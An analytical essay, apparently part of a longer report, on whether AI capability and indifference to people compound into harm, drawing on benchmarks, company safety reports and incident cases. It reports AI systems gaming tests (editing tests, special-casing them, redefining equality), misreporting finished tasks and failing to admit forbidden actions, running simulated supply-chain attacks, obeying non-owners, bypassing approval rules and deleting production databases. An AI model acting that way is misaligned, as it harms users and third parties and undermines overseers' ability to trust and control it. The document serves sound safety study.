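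All these agents ignored whatever their reward left out, so the experiment compares more and less competent versions of an indifferent system. The traffic results support the view that competence makes such a system dangerous, because success at the flawed goal harmed people more than failure did. The earlier condition A > gP therefore did not hold in that case. The four cases without a fall show that whether competence is dangerous depends on the goal.

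### Cheating on impossible tasks

Language models can pursue a flawed objective in more realistic work, such as writing software that has to pass tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two collections of coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In their main experiments, they told the models to stop and explain any contradiction. A model could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

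More capable models generally cheated more on coding problems, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of the larger software problems when one test required a wrong answer, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one wrong test.

Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. A more capable model may therefore do more harm each time it cheats, because it takes on work where people are less likely to notice the cheating.

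The instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems, so the same level of competence could go with almost constant cheating or almost none. Letting models hand a faulty task to a human also cut GPT-5's cheating on the larger problems from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

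Cheating rates of this kind depend on ability as well as willingness, because a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. The UK AI Security Institute counted attempts instead in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to reach its goal through a forbidden or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it.

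Cheating also makes competence harder to measure. METR tests how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails too often. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. METR's estimate of the task length it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. Such a model would be hard to place on a plot of harm against capability.

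### A better-behaved model that completes more attacks

GPT-6 Astra seems both safer and more dangerous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which models could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked them to attack, and the targets were outside their task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the simulated victims as people who maintain open-source code. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off for Astra.

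Yet OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings, such as unauthorised transactions. Socket reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

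These results can both be right, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. The share of runs with a completed attack is

share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* illustrates how much the second factor might have changed. On the easy challenges in one of the firm's hacking tests, Sol succeeded 14% of the time and Astra 63%. The institute's simulation was a different test, so these rates may not apply to it.

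| Assumed success rate per attempt | Runs in which Sol would have tried | Runs in which Astra would have tried |
|---|---|---|
| 14% for Sol, 63% for Astra | 45% | 46% |
| 63% for both | 10% | 46% |

Under the first assumption, the two models are almost equally willing to attack, and the difference in their completion rates comes from skill. Under the second, Astra is more than four times as willing as the other model. We cannot tell from the completion rates alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

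Even a count of attempts would not isolate the effect of competence, because the models differ in training as well as skill. OpenAI improved Astra's alignment at several stages, from choosing its original training data to grading its answers during reinforcement learning. The same problem affects comparisons between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, or between Sol and Mythos Preview, because different companies trained the models in each pair. Pan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping the reward fixed while they varied the network. An equivalent test for language models would involve training models of several sizes on the same data and rewards, then recording attempts at harm separately from successes.

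### The hot mess theory

Counting failures also reveals little about what kind of failures they are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He had asked separate groups of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by either intelligence or coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

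Rankings like these may say more about how people use the word "coherent" than about intelligence. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing. A company with thousands of staff does many things, so it looks messier even if it is far better at getting what it wants. Hägele and colleagues therefore measured models' errors directly, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

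Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the individual answers are spread around that average. The formula for error-incoherence is therefore:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a care agency asks each of two models several times how many hours of care a client needs a day, and the right answer is 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
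| Answers | Always 2 | 2 half the time, 6 half the time |
| Average answer | 2 | 4 |
| Bias² | (2 − 4)² = 4 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 4 |
| Error | 4 | 4 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 1 |

The two models have the same error, but Model A always leaves the client two hours short, while Model B does so half the time and otherwise sends help she doesn't need. The agency could correct Model B by averaging many of its answers, but this wouldn't correct Model A.

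Model A's consistency is no proof of indifference, since it might simply have learned from outdated records.

#### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues ran the study in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers. For software problems, they checked which tests the code passed each time.

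The researchers' most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and models they measured. Harder questions could explain the pattern by causing both longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes, so the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

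That comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. A short argument might support only one plausible answer to a question, while longer arguments could support several. The question itself would then make any model's answers more scattered after long reasoning. Also, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so extra thinking doesn't seem to cause incoherence by itself.

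The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Critics point out that in another model family, Gemma 3, errors became less incoherent as the models grew on four of the five groups of questions.

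In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. Critics reply that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence about a capable system that has a different goal.

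#### What a share of the error leaves out

The main criticism of the paper is that error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much systematic error remains. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1 on easy tasks, and a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8 on hard tasks. The systematic part of its error is twice as large on the hard tasks, even though the rise in error-incoherence from 50% to 80% seems to suggest a move away from consistent misbehaviour.

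Hägele and colleagues accepted that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and revised their blog post. In the revised version, they explain that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. They still think a mostly inconsistent model would be safer than a mostly consistent one with the same error, since it would be less likely to keep pursuing the same bad outcome from one run to the next.

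That is a reasonable point about deliberate, long-term schemes, but many serious accidents need only one bad run. The researchers give the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have, but a meltdown would be just as dangerous to people living nearby in either case.

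Another criticism is that the measurements miss deception. A system that hid a harmful aim and behaved well during testing would show little bias, so most of its measured errors would be random and it would look incoherent and fairly harmless. One of the researchers replied that deception fits their framework, because a deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. This is true once the system acts on its aim, but the bias appears in the data only if the tests include a situation in which it does so.

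The hot mess theory is weakest for systems whose objective is itself indifferent. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful error of the second kind. They worry that this kind would come to dominate where the objective is poor, because greater capability removes the other errors. The larger traffic agents behaved this way, and a recommender that maximises clicks could too. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking and badly chosen goals deserve relatively more attention.

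### The experienced mountain guide

The comparisons so far have given strong and weak systems the same tasks, but in practice people give stronger systems harder work. Anthropic made this argument in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the passage, which compares the model to a "careful, seasoned mountaineering guide". Such a guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote places.

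An expert climber can have more accidents than a novice if the expert takes on harder climbs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has an accident on 2% of easy climbs and 20% of hard ones, while an expert has one on 0.5% of easy climbs and 5% of hard ones. If the novice leads 100 easy climbs and the expert leads 100 hard ones, the novice will have about two accidents and the expert about five, even though the expert is four times as safe on either kind of climb. Accidents on the hard climbs are also likely to be worse.

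The expert in this story is careful, so the argument does not depend on indifference. Greater exposure can increase the total harm done even by a competent, caring system. The argument also does not show that competence makes any particular task more dangerous, since sending the novice up the hard route would be worse. The additional accidents happen because people decide to attempt more hard climbs.

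Comparing an AI system to a mountain guide is too generous to AI in one respect. Climbers choose their guide and accept the risk because they want to reach the summit, and the guide usually shares that risk by being on the same rope. People harmed by an AI system may never have agreed to the risk, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

#### Fewer failures, worse consequences

For total harm, the guide argument comes down to three quantities:

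total harm = number of tasks × failure rate × harm per failure

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions as an agent, but that these actions tend to have more dramatic consequences than those of earlier, less capable models. An unofficial summary by hugobowne, in *Overview*, puts the rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, a drop of about 31-fold. Even with the same drop in everyday use, total harm would rise if the number of tasks multiplied by the harm per failure grew more than 31-fold.

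Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether more capable systems fail less harmfully. Failure rates in tests may also differ greatly from rates in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. Some evidence suggests that exposure has grown. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, quotes the company as saying that it uses the model quite broadly, often with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models had. Affordances are the tools and access that let a model act.

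Changes in training seem to have greatly improved the model's behaviour. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and considers the final version much better, though not completely free of such behaviour. This is one company's account of its own product, but it suggests that more capable models need not fail in the same ways.

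More capable models may also make fewer honest mistakes, in which case knowing violations could become a larger share of their failures. When Anthropic examined examples of unwanted behaviour, it regularly found signs of rule-breaking or concealment in the model's internal activity, even where the written reasoning contained no clear sign of them. Anthropic chose these examples for study, however, so they can't show how large that share is. It also found no significant evidence that the model had a coherent misaligned goal.

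#### Finding rare failures before wide use

People could respond to the guide argument by limiting who uses a capable system and where. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only a limited release and urged outside users not to deploy it where reckless actions could do hard-to-reverse harm. Such limits work only if a company can recognise the dangerous uses in time.

Before letting its staff use the model as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours with a small group. The testers found early signs of several problems but missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during later internal use. Anthropic says they missed it partly because very long tasks are hard to simulate and the worst behaviour is rare.

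Some failures are too rare for a short test to find. When Anthropic asked earlier versions of the model to look for security flaws in software, they occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort in fewer than 2 of every million responses. Even at 2 per million, testers would need to examine about 350,000 responses to have an even chance of seeing one case.

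## What harm from deployed systems shows

Short tests can miss rare failures, but once a system is in everyday use, the people it hurts can complain, appeal or sue. The resulting audits, court filings and news reports help show which failure did the harm. Two useful questions are whether a working system would have caused the harm, and whether a system or operator that gave real weight to the people affected would have prevented it.

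Each question concerns a system with one failure removed and the other left in place. Suppose a system with both failures does 10 units of harm and a system with neither does none. The answers to the two questions then determine the additive contrast.

| Would a working system have caused the harm? | Would concern for people have prevented it? | What the harm required | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
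| No | Yes | Both failures together | 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +10 |
| No | No | The defect alone | 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference alone | 10 − 0 − 10 + 0 = 0 |
| Yes | No | Either failure alone | 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 |

The failures compound only in the first row. Real cases rarely fit one row exactly, because the answers are judgements about what would have happened without each failure, and removing one failure often prevents only part of the harm.

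### Fraud accusations that nobody checked

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reports that this rate applies to cases the computer had decided, so it may not hold for all 53,633.

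A critic of MiDAS told Michigan Public (2015) that only 2–3% of benefits went to fraudulent claims. If the share of claimants who commit fraud is similar, an agency that accused claimants at random would be right 2–3% of the time, compared with about 7% for MiDAS.

Part of the reason was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed. The critic also thought the system was programmed on the presumption that people were committing fraud. Its designers may have overestimated how common fraud is, or given little weight to innocent claimants.

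A working system would not have made most of these accusations. Concern for claimants would probably have prevented many of them too, because the errors were easy to find. At an error rate of 93%, an official checking ten random cases would expect to find about nine false accusations. But MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it that way. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised in autumn 2015 to have employees double-check the findings.

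#### Errors and missing recourse

People could appeal, but the state made this hard. Michigan's auditor general found that many of the accused never received notice (Michigan Public, 2016). People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages and tax refunds. Only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, so the process could correct errors for those who managed to use it.

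A hypothetical example shows how errors and poor recourse combine. Suppose a good process notifies 90% of the people it wrongly accuses, 80% of those notified appeal, and 90% of the appeals succeed. It corrects about 65% of its false accusations (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A poor process notifies only 40%, 40% of those notified appeal, and 90% of the appeals again succeed. It corrects about 14%.

| False accusations made | Left standing with good recourse | Left standing with poor recourse |
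|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 352 | 856 |

The contrast is 856 − 352 − 86 + 35 = +453, so more than half of the 856 uncorrected accusations come from the combination. In this example the two failures multiply each other's harm, because the number of uncorrected accusations is the number of errors times the share that nobody corrects. The example leaves out the distress and delay that even a successful appeal involves.

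The indifference in this case was the agency's, not the software's. Within a deadline set by state law, the agency decided how much notice to give people and whether anyone would read MiDAS's findings. MiDAS had no control over either. The agency's managers may have meant well and badly overestimated the system, but they used it to accuse tens of thousands of people before finding out whether it was right.

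Estimates of how many people MiDAS wrongly accused differ. Government Technology gives at least 20,000, while Bridge Michigan says the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and later chose Deloitte to replace the system under a $78 million contract.

### A prediction used as a limit

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, built nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lawsuit over the tool concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance.

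*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of the insurer, tells the story of lead plaintiff Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

*Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model to override doctors, knowing that it had a 90% error rate. It also alleges that the company could do this because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that it bases those decisions on federal criteria and the terms of each plan. As in the chatbot lawsuits, no court has decided which side is right.

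#### What a reversal rate can show

The 90% figure is the alleged share of *appealed* denials that the insurer reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Federal figures have the same limitation. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Across 19 insurers in June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives 2023 figures for all care that needs approval in advance.

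| Denials covered | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed per 1,000 denials | Never appealed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | About 0.2% | About 90% | About 2 | About 998 |
| Medicare Advantage, all care, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | At least 96 | About 880 |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 | 820 |

The share of denials in the last row that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 99%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the error rate, but some of them may be too ill to appeal. HHS OIG concludes only that some patients initially went without medically necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a concern.

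NaviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (July 2026) pointed out that naviHealth had denied admission to people already living in nursing homes over three times as often as to other patients. These figures concern admission rather than length of stay, and the inspector general's findings do not mention nH Predict, so they can't prove the plaintiffs' claims about the tool. They do suggest that denials in the same part of the business were often wrong.

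A successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm either. Healthcare Dive notes that patients often wait for the outcome in hospital, which can mean days of additional inpatient care.

#### Would a better prediction have helped?

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents showed that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

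Suppose that half of all patients with a certain injury need more than 20 days of care and half need fewer. Twenty days is then a reasonable prediction for a new patient. But an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 20 would cut off half of them too soon. The harm would come from using a reasonable prediction as a limit on care.

If the plaintiffs are right, a more accurate tool would have prevented only some of the harm. nH Predict differs in this way from MiDAS, which mostly harmed people through its errors, because catching real fraud does not hurt innocent claimants. An insurer saves money by paying for fewer days of care, and that goal can conflict with a patient's recovery even when every prediction is sound. In the earlier model of harm per task, this conflict raises gP, the average harm from success, and makes compounding less likely.

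The alleged indifference is again the deployer's. A patient's doctor can recognise that the patient needs care for longer than average, so listening to doctors would catch many of the tool's errors. A company that punished staff for departing from the tool would give up that protection.

#### Where the case stands

In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the plaintiffs' breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge at least partly granted the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories. HEALTH CARE un-covered lists what UnitedHealth had to disclose, including how it built nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, and how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth.

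The court has not yet certified a class. Certification would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of many other patients. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose their expert evidence on certification. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the premiums it files with regulators. The company filed its latest answer to the claims on 4 September.

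In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs seek compensation partly because they say they overpaid for their insurance by not getting the kind of review they paid for. A court might therefore decide whether UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it would review claims without deciding how accurate nH Predict was.

### The robotaxi that moved again

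On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour.

The perception error came first. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, even though her feet and lower legs were visible in one camera's view.

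The software then followed a rule that Cruise's cars should pull out of traffic after some collisions. This is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a taxi stopped in a busy lane can cause a second crash, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Suppose that blocking the lane does 1 unit of harm on average and dragging a person does 1,000. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. The software should rarely estimate the chance to be that low when the car has just hit something it can't identify. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

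The car would have stayed still if its perception system had worked or if it had followed a more cautious rule, so the dragging seems to have required both failures. It is less clear that the rule reflected indifference, because it protected other road users. Its designers may have cared about safety but underestimated how often the software would misjudge a collision. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

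Cruise's conduct afterwards is a separate matter. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired. Staff played the video in meetings with regulators but did not point out that the car had dragged her, and technical problems sometimes interrupted the playback. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

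Cruise's silence could not have caused the pedestrian's injuries, because it came after them. But it left other people exposed to cars with the same fault for about three weeks, until California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Agents with the power to delete

Software agents can do serious damage faster than people can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and was doing a routine job in a test version of the company's systems. It used a digital key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed its holder to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

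If the agent had understood what the key and the command would do, it would have had no reason to delete live data for a routine test job. Even without understanding them, a cautious agent could have asked before doing something irreversible. Either understanding or caution would have protected the database, so the two failures seem to have compounded here too.

But the companies involved could have prevented the deletion without improving the agent. They could have limited the key to web domains, kept backups beyond its reach, or required a person to approve deletions. An appeal process like the one Michigan needed would have been little use, because the harm was complete in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", but this is weak evidence of what it understood at the time, since a model can write a convincing apology whatever led to the mistake.

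In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a business founder's production database even though he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Because the agent had been given that instruction, this case is closer to disregard for a known limit than the PocketOS deletion is, though the agent might have lost track of the instruction or misjudged what its commands would do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a ban typed into a prompt is not a real boundary, because an agent weighs it against its other instructions.

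Even an enforced limit can fail if the agent inherits access rights that bypass it. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent received the engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and one service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

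#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal without permission. An essay on Crooked Timber criticises the coverage for treating the agent as the culprit. Its example is a user who asks a chatbot to find Australian medicine statistics and ends up with a breach of Medicare's site. The essay argues that either the user or the AI company has made a mistake in such a case and should pay for it, and that each should be liable for the full amount if nobody can tell which of them made it.

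This is a sensible way to encourage companies to be careful, but it doesn't show which failure occurred. An agent might have mistaken a private page for a public one, in which case better judgement would have kept it out. Or it might have recognised that it lacked permission and carried on because the data would complete its task. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what the user asked for and what the portal had shown the agent.

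People also can't hold an operator liable if they don't know who it is. People accused by MiDAS knew which agency to appeal to if they received the notice, but an AI agent's operator can be harder to identify. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out that the victim sees the agent's actions, while the company hosting its model has the account records, and neither can easily connect the two. They propose placing a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code in a support message, where a harmful agent will read it. The hosting company could then search its logs for the phrase and find the account.

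#### *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such failures in AI agents. They gave the agents long-term memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage, and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

In the eleven cases the paper describes, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, ran destructive commands and spread unsafe practices to one another. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

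In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret that she had sent by email. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its local email set-up. This left its owner without a working mailbox, but the original message remained on the email provider's server. A competent agent would have admitted that it couldn't delete the message, and one that gave more weight to its owner would have asked him before wiping anything. The agent was not indifferent to everyone, though, because it went to great lengths to protect a stranger's secret.

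In another case, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A rule against revealing such numbers protects people only if the agent recognises every way of revealing one.

The study is good evidence that capable agents can fail in these ways when they have real tools and deal with several people at once. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and reported the most informative ones.

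### The answers compared

| Case | Would a working system have caused the harm? | Would concern for people have prevented it? | Where the lack of concern was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mostly no | Mostly yes, through checks and proper notice | The state agency |
| nH Predict, as alleged | Partly, because a sound average can be a bad limit | Mostly yes | The insurer |
| Cruise, the dragging | No | Probably, through a rule to stay still | Possibly in the rule |
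| Cruise, the risk to others afterwards | No | Yes, by telling regulators promptly | The company |
| PocketOS | No | Yes, by asking first or limiting access | The agent, the companies, or both |
| Replit | Probably not | Probably | Possibly the agent |
| Medicare portal | Depends on what the user asked for | Depends on what the agent could tell | Unknown |
| *Agents of Chaos*, the mailbox | No | Yes, by asking the owner | The agent, towards its owner |

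Most of these cases fit the first row of the earlier table, where the harm requires both failures. But they are a poor sample, because well-known cases tend to be those in which something went wrong and nobody stopped it. A wrong accusation that an official corrects the same day rarely makes the news, and neither does a database that a company restores within the hour.

### Why incident databases can't yet measure compounding

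A large collection of incidents may not solve this problem. On 17 June 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,505 entries, and the AIAAIC repository, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, had 2,249. AIAAIC had just over 800 when Raji and colleagues drew on it for their study of AI failures. That growth could mean that AI does more harm, that people use it more, or that journalists write about it more.

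Each entry in the AIAAIC collection summarises a case and links to news reports about it. The AIAAIC team has also used the collection to define nine types of harm. The types describe what happened to people, so a wrongful denial of benefits would count as the same type whether it came from an error or from an objective that ignored claimants.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined the interaction between people and agents instead. They found 695 relevant incidents in the two databases and sorted them into 12 categories of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what its user had asked for. Another 152 involved an error that nobody noticed in time, and 42 involved harm that nobody could effectively repair. An incident could belong to several categories, which helps in studying combinations. However, the researchers chose to rely on observable evidence rather than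 inferred intentions, so no category identifies indifference. That was reasonable, because indifference is hard to infer even from full transcripts.

#### Counts without rates

The bigger problem is that the databases record incidents but not how many times people used each system without harm. The additive contrast compares harm per use, and using incident counts instead can give a very different result. In the invented example below, the two failures do not compound.

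| System | Incidents per million uses | Millions of uses | Incidents | Share reported | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Defective only | 4 | 50 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Indifferent only | 24 | 10 | 240 | 10% | 24 |
| Both failures | 27 | 10 | 270 | 30% | 81 |

The true contrast is 27 − 4 − 24 + 1 = 0. The database entries give 81 − 10 − 24 + 5 = +52, which looks like strong compounding only because journalists are more likely to report on a system that both makes mistakes and ignores its victims. Complete reporting would not fix the problem, because people use the safer systems much more. Counting all the incidents gives 270 − 200 − 240 + 100 = −70, which wrongly suggests that the failures overlap.

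Wang, Zhu and colleagues decline to estimate how common any failure is. They warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and cases covered in English. The two databases also overlap little. Among 36 entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, only six incidents appeared in both. The researchers checked 280 entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found.

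#### Details that the records leave out

Neither database has a field for how independently an agent was acting, how many steps it had taken since a person last gave input, whether anyone had to approve the harmful step, whether people could undo it, or whom it harmed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend recording all of these. This information would help investigators judge whether a more careful operator could have prevented the harm. They would also need to record what the operator knew about the system's errors and when.

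Even then, incident records would leave out most of the errors that people caught in time. In the earlier model, whether the failures compound depends partly on the share of errors that a caring system catches, and that share can't be estimated from a list of the errors that nobody caught.

Routine administrative records are more promising because they include the cases in which nothing went wrong. The HHS inspector general could compare naviHealth's denial rate with other insurers' because the data covered every request for admission, not just the disputed ones. The inspector general recommends that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. The office also recommended investigating why so many denials fail on appeal and why denial rates vary so widely, but Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected those recommendations.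 If insurers also had to record which decisions involved a predictive tool and whether a doctor had reviewed them, researchers could compare error rates with and without each.
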